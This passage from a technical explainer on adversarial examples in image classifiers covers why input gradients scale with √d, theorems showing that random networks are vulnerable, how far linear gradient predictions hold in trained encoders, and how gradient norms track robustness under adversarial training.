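The single neuron described earlier has d input pixels and initial weights with a typical size of 1/√d. If each pixel changes by ε in the worst direction, it moves the output by about ε/√d, and all d pixels together move it by about ε√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace the size of the weights to the way people initialise networks. If the pixel values have a typical size of 1 and the weights have variance v, the neuron's output has variance dv. Choosing v = 1/d keeps signals from fading or exploding as they pass from layer to layer. The output then stays at about 1 in size however many pixels there are, so the per-pixel perturbation needed to reverse its sign shrinks as 1/√d.

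Smaller initial weights, of size 1/d, would stop the worst-case effect from growing with d, but they would also shrink the output to about 1/√d, and after several such layers almost no signal would remain for training. The result also holds if the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length rather than on the change to each pixel. Changing every pixel by ε gives a perturbation of length ε√d, and the weight vector has length about 1, so the largest linear effect of a perturbation of that length is again about ε√d.

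Their theorem extends the argument to deep networks that use ReLU, the function that passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is a sum over all the paths from the pixel to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active, and zero otherwise. When this sum is squared, the cross-terms between different paths average to zero because the weights are random with mean zero, so the expected square of the derivative is the sum of the paths' expected squares.

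Suppose the input has d pixels and the layers after it have n₁, n₂ and so on neurons. Standard initialisation gives a weight into a neuron with n inputs a variance of 2/n, and about half of the ReLUs are active, so each connection contributes a factor of 2/n × 1/2 = 1/n. A whole path from a pixel to the logit therefore contributes 1/(d n₁ n₂ …) to the mean square of the logit's derivative with respect to that pixel. There are n₁ n₂ … such paths, so the mean square is 1/d, whatever the depth or layer sizes. Each derivative is therefore about 1/√d in size, the gradient's Euclidean length doesn't depend on d, and the effect of a fixed per-pixel budget grows as √d.

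The theorem also covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, as long as every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output. This is almost true away from the image's edges. The proof assumes that the activity of each ReLU is independent of the weights, which is an approximation. It doesn't cover networks with shortcut connections around their layers, or layers that average neighbouring values, since the weights of averaging layers are fixed rather than random. The theory predicts smaller gradients for networks with averaging layers, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that these networks did become more robust after training, but they were still more vulnerable than predicted, with gradients about ten times as large as at the start of training.

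### Enlarging CIFAR-10 images

Training changes the weights, so the √d rule might not hold afterwards. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained convolutional networks on each size. The networks had the same number of parameters and very similar structures, with the convolutions spread out on larger images so that each one covered a similar part of the picture. Copying pixels adds no information and makes the task no harder, so comparing networks across sizes isolates the effect of input dimension better than comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet.

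An image with 256 pixels per side has 64 times as many values as one with 32, so the rule predicts that the gradient's absolute values will sum to about eight times as much. After training, the average sum for the loss gradient on test images did grow in proportion to the square root of the number of values, and more attacks succeeded on the larger images. The attacks used projected gradient descent and could change each value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of a gray level. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size.

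Ordinary training led to this growth, but larger images don't make it inevitable. A network could average each 8-by-8 block of copies and then process the result as it would the original image. Each copy would have 1/64 of the original pixel's derivative, so the 64 absolute values would add up to the original one, and the enlargement wouldn't help a per-pixel attack.

Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, brought the networks closer to this behaviour. The larger the perturbations used in training, the more slowly vulnerability grew with √d, until the dependence broke down. Accuracy on clean images barely changed at first and began to fall when the dependence had nearly gone. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness was about the same at every image size, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels per side. When the same group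 used photographs with real detail at 256 pixels per side, adversarial training achieved a better trade-off at full size than on reduced copies. Shrinking images is therefore a poor defence when the extra pixels carry information.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that after about 50 passes through the data, the gradients at the training images kept shrinking and no longer depended on image size, even without adversarial training. The gradients at the test images, however, grew and still scaled as √d. The researchers suggest that, away from the training images, networks tend to return to the gradient properties they had at initialisation. If so, results about random networks could help us understand trained ones.

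### One gradient step in a random network

A large gradient at the input does not prove that an adversarial example exists, since the slope might flatten before the boundary. Several theorems rule out this flattening, but only for untrained networks with random weights. They consider a simplified classifier with a single output f, which chooses one class if f is positive and the other if f is negative, so |f| acts as the margin.

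Daniely and Shacham proved the first such result in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). If each layer of a random ReLU network is smaller than the one before, most inputs x have an adversarial example at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the input's Euclidean length and d is its number of dimensions. Following the gradient in many small steps finds such an example.

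Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step is enough to change the answer of a network with one hidden layer and random weights. If an input with d values is scaled to length √d, the output is at most about 1 in size and the gradient's length is about 1, both with high probability. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is therefore at most about 1, which is 1/√d of the input's length. For 3,072 input values, that fraction is 1.8%, up to a constant factor.

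The proof must also show that the gradient hardly changes over so short a step. For smooth activation functions (the nonlinear functions that the neurons apply), the second derivatives are at most about 1/√d in any direction, apart from logarithmic factors. A step of length 1 therefore changes the gradient by only about 1/√d, while the gradient's length is about 1. As the number of inputs d grows, the network follows its linear prediction more closely over this distance. Bubeck and colleagues present this as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that excessive linearity causes adversarial examples.

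ReLU needs a different proof, because the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. The proof shows that only a small share of the neurons can switch during a short move. It requires more neurons than input dimensions, and both proofs require that the number of neurons not grow exponentially with d. For ReLU, there is also a single direction, depending on the weights but not on the input, that works about as well as the gradient, so the same perturbation can fool the network on many inputs.

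In experiments on networks with one hidden layer and more than 50 input dimensions and 50 neurons, a single step along the gradient changed the output's sign for every input tested. The smallest multiple of the gradient that changed the sign stayed roughly constant as the network grew. The same held for networks with up to six hidden layers, although the deeper networks had to be larger before every attempt succeeded.

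The limit on the number of neurons left open the possibility that extremely wide networks are safer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed that limit. Its theorem covers networks with any fixed number of layers. The activation function can be any non-constant continuous function whose derivative exists and is continuous almost everywhere, and grows no faster than a polynomial. As the input dimension and layer widths grow, the probability that one gradient step changes the answer approaches 1, while the step becomes negligible relative to the input's norm.

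They could allow so much because their proof only requires the network to be nearly linear along the gradient, not in every direction around x. This creates a difficulty, since the gradient depends on the same random weights as the network's output. To handle this, they split the first layer's weights into the part that acts on x and the part perpendicular to x. For Gaussian weights these parts are independent, so they can fix the first and treat the second as fresh random numbers. They then continue in a similar way through the later layers.

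Montanari and Wu warn that very deep networks may behave differently. Their bound on the perturbation's size becomes useless when the number of layers is exponential in d. Some random networks that deep give almost the same output for every input, so a gradient step can't change their answer. Adversarial examples must exist for deep networks that give both answers often enough, but the function becomes rougher with depth, so a single gradient step is less likely to find one.

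### Convolutional networks

None of these proofs covered convolutional networks, whose shared weights make them less random than fully connected ones. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that random convolutional networks, including those that use ReLU, have adversarial examples. The proof considers all rotations of an input's values. In high dimensions, if a substantial share of these rotations receive each answer, nearly all of them lie close to one that receives the other answer. The proof shows that an adversarial example is nearby but not how to find it, and the distance it guarantees is larger than necessary.

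In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel fill both gaps. For any fixed input whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95 over the random weights. The bound does not grow with d, the number of input values across all positions and channels. If most of the entries are not close to zero, the input's length ‖x‖ is about √d, so the distance is of order ‖x‖/√d.

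A distance of about ‖x‖/√d is nearly the shortest possible in general. A random linear function w·x, where each weight has variance 1, typically has a value of size about ‖x‖, and its gradient w has length about √d. For a linear function, the margin divided by the gradient's length is the exact distance, which here is about ‖x‖/√d.

The proof rests on three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability for suitable constants a and C:

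- The output at x is at most a in size.
- The gradient at x has a length of at least C.
- Anywhere within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient differs from the gradient at x by at most C/3.

Suppose the output is positive, and take a straight step of length 2a/C against the gradient at x. The output initially falls at a rate of at least C. By the third lemma, this rate decreases by at most C/3 along the step, so it never drops below 2C/3. The output therefore falls by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so it becomes negative. If the output is negative, the step follows the gradient instead.

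The linear prediction could fail if the gradient changes too much, so the third lemma, which takes the most work to prove, bounds that change. Daniely and Mehalel's bound is a product of three factors. Two stay constant, and the third tends to zero as the number of positions in the image grows. To control the constant factors, they bound how much a random convolution can stretch its input by breaking the input into frequencies, as in Fourier analysis. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, so one enormous matrix reduces to many small ones, to which standard results about random matrices apply.

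The theorem has stricter conditions than Daniely's earlier result. The activation function must be smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. The number of layers must stay constant as the input grows, and the number of channels can't increase too much from one layer to the next. In every layer, including the input, the number of channels must be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions, which may exclude ordinary images because they have only three colour channels. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

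### What training changes

Deployed networks are trained, and *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) cautions that properties of random networks may not hold after training. The theorems at least show that a network starts out vulnerable, so any robustness has to come from training. For small networks, there is some evidence that training does not provide it. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) identify settings in which a trained ReLU network with one hidden layer can be fooled by small perturbations, even though a robust network would fit the same data. According to Montanari and Wu, that result applies when there are at most about √d training examples, where d is the number of input values. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so the limit is about 55 images, while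 the training set has 50,000.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* studies the case where the training data lie in a flat subspace of the input space, and proves that trained networks with one hidden layer have adversarial examples outside it. The random initial weights still matter after training because each gradient update to a first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of training inputs. The update therefore lies in the same subspace, and the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random starting values. The enlarged CIFAR-10 images lie in such a subspace, with 3,072 dimensions out of 196,608. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used deep convolutional networks, which the proof doesn't cover, but leftover random weights of this kind would help explain why the √d growth survived training.

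## How far from an input the linear prediction holds

A linear prediction uses the gradient at the original input for the whole perturbation, so it is wrong to the extent that the gradient changes along the way. The gradient changes gradually in a network built from smooth functions, but in a ReLU network it stays constant for a short distance and then jumps.

### Error in smooth networks

Let f be a logit or a margin. The true change in f is the sum of the slopes along the path from x to x + δ:

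f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tδ)·δ dt

The linear prediction is ∇f(x)·δ. Subtracting it leaves the error R:

R = ∫₀¹ [∇f(x + tδ) − ∇f(x)]·δ dt

Suppose that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, with all lengths Euclidean. At a fraction t of the way along the path, it then differs from its starting value by at most Lt‖δ‖. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the quantity inside the integral is at most Lt‖δ‖². Since t integrates to 1/2,

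|R| ≤ (L/2)‖δ‖²

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument in *Adversarial LassoNet* to estimate the worst small perturbation of an input from a single gradient.

The two-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, with Z_A = 6x₁x₂ + x₂, has L = 6. When the first pixel brightens by 0.01 and the second darkens by 0.02, ‖δ‖² is 0.0005, the bound is 0.0015, and the error is 0.0012. When both changes are ten times as large, the bound is 0.15 and the error is 0.12.

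The error matters relative to the size of the predicted change. For a step δ along the gradient, the predicted change is ‖∇f(x)‖‖δ‖, so the relative error is at most L‖δ‖/(2‖∇f(x)‖), which is below 10% for any step shorter than ‖∇f(x)‖/(5L). For the two-pixel classifier at (0.5, 0.4), this bound guarantees a relative error below 10% for steps shorter than 0.155, and the error actually reaches 10% at 0.176.

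Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the guaranteed range, because it scales the gradient and L by the same factor. Training that shortens the gradient lengthens the range only if it reduces L by a larger factor. If L stays the same, the range shrinks along with the gradient.

### Activation regions in ReLU networks

ReLU networks don't satisfy the condition on L. The condition limits how fast the gradient can change, but the derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero, so no finite L is large enough. Huang and colleagues mistakenly write that ReLU networks also satisfy the condition because ReLU is Lipschitz, which only limits how fast ReLU's output can change.

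ReLU networks need a different description, which Zhang and Wu (2020) give in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*. A neuron in the first layer is active when w·x + b is positive, where w is its list of weights and b is a constant, so the inputs that activate it lie on one side of a flat boundary. As long as no first-layer neuron switches on or off, the input to each second-layer neuron is also a linear function of x plus a constant, so each second-layer neuron adds another flat boundary. The same is true of each later layer as long as no neuron in the layers before it switches. The inputs that activate exactly the same neurons as x form a convex region around x, called an activation region.

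Inside this region every logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, so the linear prediction is exact. The distance from x to a boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. For a neuron in a later layer, w is the gradient of the neuron's input with respect to the pixels. The prediction is exact in every direction up to the smallest of these distances. That distance may be tiny because there are so many boundaries. Zhang and Wu's digit classifier had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, which gave 3,072 boundaries around each image. They found that regions on the class border between a test image and the average image of another class were usually narrower than those around test images. Regions where an adversarial perturbation crossed a class border were closer in width to those around test images.

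Crossing one boundary usually adds little error to the linear prediction. A ReLU neuron outputs zero at its boundary, so the logit doesn't jump there and only its slope changes. In a network with one hidden layer, where neuron k contributes a_k max(0, w_k·x + b_k) to the logit, crossing that neuron's boundary changes the gradient by a_k w_k. The resulting error starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance travelled beyond the boundary.

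Suppose 1,000 active neurons each contribute 0.01 to a slope of 10. When one switches off, the slope falls by 0.1%. If 100 switch off, evenly spaced along the path, the slope at the end is 10% lower, but the change predicted from the starting slope is only about 5% too large. Real neurons have contributions of both signs, so some of the changes cancel. Zhang and Wu found that the gradient in one region is closely related to the gradients in the regions around it. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network during training, weakened this relation slightly.

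*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) gives a version of the remainder bound that allows for these jumps. It assumes that the gradient changes by at most ε + φ(‖v‖) over a distance ‖v‖, where φ is increasing and the constant ε covers the jumps. The prediction error is then at most ‖δ‖(ε + φ(‖δ‖)), which is small compared with the largest possible linear change, ‖∇f(x)‖‖δ‖, if ε and φ(‖δ‖) are both small compared with ‖∇f(x)‖. Bubeck and colleagues used the same idea for networks with one hidden layer, requiring the gradient to be stable only over distances as long as the perturbation, not over infinitely short ones.

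A single neuron can still make the linear prediction badly wrong if its contribution is large enough. The backdoor in the two-pixel classifier is one such neuron. It has no effect until the two pixels add up to 1.8, but brightening each by another 0.05 then raises Z_B by 5.

### Measuring the linear range

Neither description gives a distance for a real network, because L is hard to compute and the nearest boundary is a poor guide to when the error becomes large. Szymkowiak and colleagues therefore measured the distance directly in image encoders, which turn an image into a list of 384 to 2,048 numbers called an embedding. In a classifier, one final linear layer turns the embedding into logits.

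They moved each image x a distance η in a direction u of length 1 and recorded how far the embedding moved. The Jacobian J, here the matrix of the embedding's derivatives, predicts a movement of ηJu. Both movements are vectors, so they can differ in length and in direction, and the researchers used one measure for each:

- The size ratio is the mean squared length of the actual movement divided by the mean squared length of the predicted one. Both means are over many directions u.
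- The mean cosine is the cosine of the angle between the actual and predicted movements, averaged over the same directions.

The size ratio and the mean cosine both equal 1 when the linear prediction is perfect. The departure scale is the smallest η at which either measure falls outside its tolerance. At a tolerance of 10%, the size ratio must stay between 0.9 and 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, and the mean cosine must be at least 0.9.

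The two limits allow different amounts of error. The size ratio compares squared lengths, so a value of 0.9 means that the embedding moved only about 5% less far than predicted. A cosine of 0.9 means that it moved at an angle of 26 degrees to the predicted direction. At that angle, an embedding that moves exactly the predicted distance ends up 45% of that distance away from the predicted point. Both measures are also averages, so in some directions the embedding departs from the linear prediction earlier than the departure scale indicates.

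Three of the seven main encoders were trained on labelled images (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16), two on unlabelled images (DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2-T), and two on images paired with text (CLIP and SigLIP 2). Szymkowiak and colleagues tested each encoder on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, at 17 values of η, each about 1.8 times the previous one. The values range from 0.0066 to 66 gray levels, expressed as a root-mean-square change per pixel value. The largest change a random perturbation makes to any pixel value is about five times the root-mean-square.

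For each image, they drew 1,024 random directions and tested each along with its opposite. If the embedding moves slightly farther than predicted in one direction, it tends to move slightly less than predicted in the opposite one, and without the pairs this could look like an early departure from the linear prediction. To check the procedure, they ran it on artificial encoders whose departure scales they could calculate. The measured scales were within 2% of the calculated ones for every image, and a purely linear encoder never departed from the prediction.

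### Less than one gray level

The median departure scales below are in gray levels. The sensitive direction is the Jacobian's first right singular vector, along which the predicted movement is largest.

| Encoder | Random directions, 10% tolerance | Random directions, 50% tolerance | Most sensitive direction, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.007 or less |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
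| ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.007 or less |
| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | 0.15 | 0.74 | about 0.013 |
| CLIP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.007 or less |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.007 or less |

Along random directions, at least 94% of the images in every encoder departed from the linear prediction before one gray level. Rounding a photograph to 8-bit pixel values introduces an error of about 0.29 gray levels, which is more than the median departure scale of every encoder except DINOv2. The usual attack budget on CIFAR-10, eight gray levels, is about 50 times ResNet-50's departure scale. A trigger that turns a 3-by-3 patch of a CIFAR-10 image from black to white changes the image by about 24 gray levels by the same root-mean-square measure.

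The range is also short for other kinds of images and for smoother perturbations. When Szymkowiak and colleagues tested the three supervised encoders on unusual photographs, deliberately difficult photographs and computer-generated images, the median ranges were between 0.07 and 0.20 gray levels. With perturbations that vary slowly across the image, they were between 0.07 and 0.40. Images with a lot of fine texture, such as grass or foliage, tended to have longer ranges than images with large plain areas.

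The linear prediction failed at a much smaller distance from the input along the most sensitive direction than along a random one, even though the predicted change was about 130 to 220 times as large. For the same remainder, a larger linear change would make the relative error smaller, so the encoders must also curve far more sharply in the sensitive direction. This matters for security because adversarial attacks follow gradients. The gradient of any logit is a combination of the Jacobian's singular vectors, and attackers look for directions in which the network is sensitive.

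### Above and below the prediction

Beyond the departure scale, the error depends on the direction of the perturbation. As random perturbations grew, the median size ratio rose above 1, peaked at 0.66 to 3.7 gray levels, and fell back below 1 somewhere between 4 and 20 gray levels. The peak ratio ranged from 1.3 for ResNet-50 to 8.0 for CLIP. A ratio of 8.0 means that CLIP's embedding moved about 2.8 times as far as the Jacobian predicted.

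Along the most sensitive direction, the embedding moved only about 2% to 18% as far as predicted even at 1.17 gray levels, where the size ratio was between 0.0006 and 0.032. A sensitivity score based on the largest singular value would therefore overstate the effect of a one-gray-level change in that direction by a factor of 5 to 40.

The Jacobian also predicts no response along most of the input's dimensions (at least 98.6% of them for ResNet-50). Szymkowiak and colleagues moved images in such directions. For most images, the response reached the level predicted for an ordinary random direction when the change was about one gray level. A predicted response of zero is therefore poor evidence that a network ignores changes of practical size.

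The encoder remains sensitive along random directions even when the embedding moves less far than the linear prediction. Szymkowiak and colleagues tracked the embedding's velocity, J(x + tu)u, as the image moved steadily away from x. In the four encoders they examined, the mean squared speed rose to between 2.3 and 6.3 times its starting value and stayed above its starting value at every scale measured. But the velocity also changed direction, and in the supervised encoders it had lost half of its alignment with its starting direction by about 0.3 gray levels. Because its path wound, the embedding ended up closer to its starting point than if it had moved in a straight line at its original speed.

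### DeepFool and ODIN

Most of these measurements are of embeddings, and the linear prediction may hold over a longer or shorter distance for logits. A margin is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers plus a constant, so only the part of the embedding's error that lies along those weights affects it. An error nearly perpendicular to the weights may have little effect on the margin. But even a small error in the embedding can matter a great deal when the Jacobian predicts that the margin will barely change.

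Szymkowiak and colleagues provide direct evidence on logits. They tested two published methods on four ImageNet classifiers, using the directions and step sizes that the methods choose. One method, DeepFool, steps to the nearest class boundary that the gradients predict and goes 2% beyond it. If the linear prediction were correct, the first step would always change the label. It did so in only 8.5% to 39.4% of the images, depending on the classifier.

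The linear prediction of the margin was much more accurate than these percentages suggest. In the median image, the first step moved the margin by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. With an overshoot of only 2%, a margin has to move by at least 98% of the predicted amount to change sign, so a fairly good prediction can still fail this test. Consistent with this shortfall, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* found that linear estimates of the distance to a boundary are usually too short.

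The first steps had median sizes of only 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels, but the median departure scales in the same directions were 0.04 or less. When the step was longer than the departure scale, it changed the label in 0.2% to 6.0% of images for three of the classifiers and in 25.5% for ConvNeXt-T. When it was no longer than the departure scale, it changed the label in 57% to 90% of images. Some of these steps still failed, as expected, because a 10% tolerance allows a larger shortfall than a 2% overshoot can make up.

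DeepFool still works because it recomputes the gradient at each step. The median number of steps was one when the first step stayed within the departure scale, two when it was up to three times that scale, and three or four when it was more than ten times that scale. The final perturbation's length was typically within 0.6% of the shortest length that changes the label in the same direction.

The other method, ODIN, detects images unlike those in a classifier's training data. It scores an image by dividing the logits by 1,000, applying softmax and taking the largest probability. Before computing the final score, it shifts every pixel value by 0.357 gray levels in the direction that should raise the logarithm of that probability, according to the gradient. Dividing by 1,000 makes softmax almost linear, so the score's logarithm closely follows the difference between the largest logit and the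 average logit. Szymkowiak and colleagues confirmed that the prediction error came from the encoder, not from softmax.

ODIN's step went beyond the departure scale for every image with both ResNets, and for at least 93% of images with each of the other two classifiers. The score still changed in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of what the gradient predicted. A gradient can therefore remain useful well beyond the distance at which its numerical prediction fails, if the method needs only the direction. The same could be true of a score used only to rank networks, but the ODIN results do not establish this.

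### What adversarial training does to the range

Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the departure scales of 11 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. A larger scale would mean that a network is more linear and that its gradients are trustworthy over longer distances. Seven of the networks had trained on perturbations with a limited Euclidean length, from 0.03 to 5. Their median departure scales were all between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels, no larger than the 0.23 of a similar network without adversarial training.

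Adversarial training with the largest budget reduced the mean squared length of the linear prediction by a factor of about 1,700 compared with no adversarial training, so the predicted movement under random noise became about 41 times smaller. But the peak of the median size ratio rose from 2.6 to 658, and it occurred at 37 gray levels instead of 3.7. At that distance, the embedding moved about 26 times as far as the Jacobian predicted. Measuring only the Jacobian would therefore greatly underestimate how strongly this network responds to large random perturbations.

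The remainder bound helps explain this. Training can shrink the gradient and the rate at which it changes by similar factors, which leaves the range over which the linear prediction holds about the same. The training may still have succeeded, because a network can resist attacks without being linear.

Adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel value had a different effect. With limits of one, two and four gray levels, ResNet-50's departure scale rose from 0.23 to 0.46, 0.43 and 0.38. With a limit of four, ConvNeXt-T's rose from 0.13 to 0.42 and ViT-S/16's from 0.23 to 0.77. But with a limit of eight, ResNet-50's fell to 0.09. Adversarial training can therefore lengthen the linear range by a factor of about two or three, although the range stayed below one gray level in all of these networks.

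### Studies that find longer ranges

Other research reports that linear predictions work for much larger perturbations. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (Adams and Venturi, 2026) reports that these predictions give accurate statistics for relatively large changes in the input, even after some neurons have switched. The networks in the paper use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. "Random" in the title refers to uncertainty about the inputs and weights of trained networks, not to untrained networks with random weights.

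Diamzon and Venturi (2025) tested the linear prediction in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*. They trained networks with 64 neurons per layer to apply an integral formula to a function, represented by its values at 31 points. They added random noise of up to ±β to every value, ran 100,000 noisy inputs through the network, and compared the spread of the outputs with the Jacobian's prediction. At β = 1.5, the predicted correlations between outputs were within 0.05 of the measured ones, although the predicted and measured distributions began to differ slightly in shape at about β = 1. Predictions worked as well with 20 layers as with one, and the researchers suggest that the errors from different layers tend to cancel.

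These results conflict less with the image experiments than they appear to, because Diamzon and Venturi tested whether the Jacobian predicts the distribution of outputs over many noisy inputs. That prediction can be accurate even when the prediction for each input is wrong, if the errors average out. For ResNet-50, the range of the linear prediction depended heavily on the criterion. The mean cosine, which compares the actual and predicted movements direction by direction, fell below 0.5 at a median of 0.82 gray levels, while the size ratio, which compares only the average squared movement, stayed within its 50% tolerance until 6.5 gray levels.

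But the criterion can't explain everything, because CLIP's size ratio left the same tolerance at 0.17 gray levels. The task probably matters too. Diamzon and Venturi used two formulas. One was linear, so a network that had learned it well would have to respond almost linearly. The other contained only linear and quadratic terms. An image encoder has to distinguish a thousand kinds of object from 150,528 pixel values, which probably requires much sharper changes. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that changing only the labels also affects the range. When they trained small CIFAR-10 networks on randomly shuffled labels, the departure scales were 2.5 to 3.2 times as long as with the true labels.

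Adams and Venturi also found that linear prediction had a limited range in a network they trained to simulate a chaotic system with three variables, feeding each output back in as the next input. When they used the Jacobian to carry a single bell-shaped distribution forward, the predicted variance was too large at first and diverged after about 200 steps. They got accurate results by following 100 or more separate points, computing a Jacobian for each, and replacing the points with fresh samples every 10 to 50 steps. Like DeepFool, this method starts again from a new point before the error becomes too large.

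Bartlett and colleagues proved that deep ReLU networks with random weights are close to linear in a ball around a given input that is large enough to contain an adversarial example. Their proof assumes layers far wider than those of any real network. The width of the narrowest layer must exceed some power, at least the 240th, of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. They left open whether the networks stay close to linear after training.

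For two of the image encoders, the linear prediction held much farther from the input before training than after. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured median departure scales of 13.2 gray levels for ConvNeXt-T and 6.9 for ViT-S/16 before training, and 0.12 and 0.16 after. In another ConvNeXt-T, the range shrank to 1.4 gray levels after the first pass over the training images and to 0.17 after 128 passes. Random weights don't guarantee a long range, though, since the untrained ResNet-50 departed from the linear prediction at 0.26 gray levels. In a family of smaller ResNets with 8 to 218 layers, the range was inversely proportional to depth before training but nearly the same at every depth afterward.

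*Neural Expansion* measured how far the input to fully connected MNIST networks could move before the cosine between the actual and predicted outputs fell below 0.95. Before training, the distance was 0.2 to 0.4 in every direction. After training, it was about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and 1.2 in the least sensitive ones. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the distances after training equal changes of about 3.6 and 11 gray levels per pixel when spread evenly over the image. As in the image encoders, the linear prediction held over the shortest distances in the sensitive directions, but training made these small digit classifiers more linear overall.

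## Whether gradient size tracks adversarial vulnerability

In several experiments, networks with larger gradients were much easier to attack, even though the changes an attack makes may be too large for gradients to predict their effect accurately. Attacks on image classifiers usually change each pixel value by one to eight gray levels, and the image encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured departed from the linear predictions given by their gradients at much smaller changes.

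### Gradient norm and attack success

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks that had the same architecture but different defences. They penalised the norm of the loss gradient in some networks and trained others on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step or with projected gradient descent. They used each method at several strengths, then attacked every network with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3 gray levels. When they plotted the share of images whose class changed against the average gradient norm, the networks fell close to a single curve, whatever the training method.

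A short calculation explains why penalties and adversarial training gave such similar networks. Suppose that training minimises the average of two losses, one at the original image and one after the worst perturbation of up to ε per pixel. To first order, the perturbation adds ε‖∇L‖₁ to the loss, so the average is

L(x) + (ε/2)‖∇L(x)‖₁

For small ε, training on such examples is therefore the same as penalising the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Penalising the Euclidean norm instead made almost no difference, because the two norms were nearly proportional across the networks.

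The same pattern appears in much larger networks. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) examines public ImageNet classifiers on 10,000 images. The classifiers are ResNet-50 and two sizes of the Swin Transformer, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. The paper measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with changes of up to four gray levels. The gradient norms below are sums of absolute values. The last two columns separate the images that the network still classified correctly after ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) from the rest.

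| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean gradient norm | Mean norm, images still correct after PGD | Mean norm, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.35% | 0% | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 63.99% | 34.96% | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B, ordinary | 84.84% | 0% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 76.86% | 56.16% | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
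| Swin-L, ordinary | 86.13% | 0% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L, adversarial | 78.53% | 59.56% | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

The adversarially trained networks have mean gradient norms 53 to 104 times smaller than the ordinary ones. Among the three adversarially trained networks, those with smaller norms are also more accurate under attack. The ordinary networks can't be ranked by accuracy under attack, because AutoAttack succeeded on every image.

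The difference between the last two columns partly reflects ordinary errors, not sensitivity to small perturbations, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. The "other images" include those that the network misclassified before any attack, which make up more than half of the group for the adversarially trained Swin-B. A misclassified image tends to have a large loss gradient anyway, because the network assigns most of its probability to wrong classes.

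### Training for small gradients

A correlation can't establish that small gradients make a network robust, since adversarial training might produce both. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this by training a Swin-B to have small loss gradients at unaltered images, without ever showing it an adversarial example. They minimised

0.8 L(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇L(x)‖₁

with ε equal to four gray levels. The division by σ = 0.225 is there because the pixel values are divided by about that amount before they enter the network. The second term is thus 1.2 times the linear prediction of the largest rise in the loss that a four-gray-level attack can cause. Relative to the first term its weight is 1.5, the same as giving equal weight to the loss and to the predicted effect of a six-gray-level attack.

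The table gives the resulting accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack with three budgets.

| Training of Swin-B | Clean | One gray level | Two gray levels | Four gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

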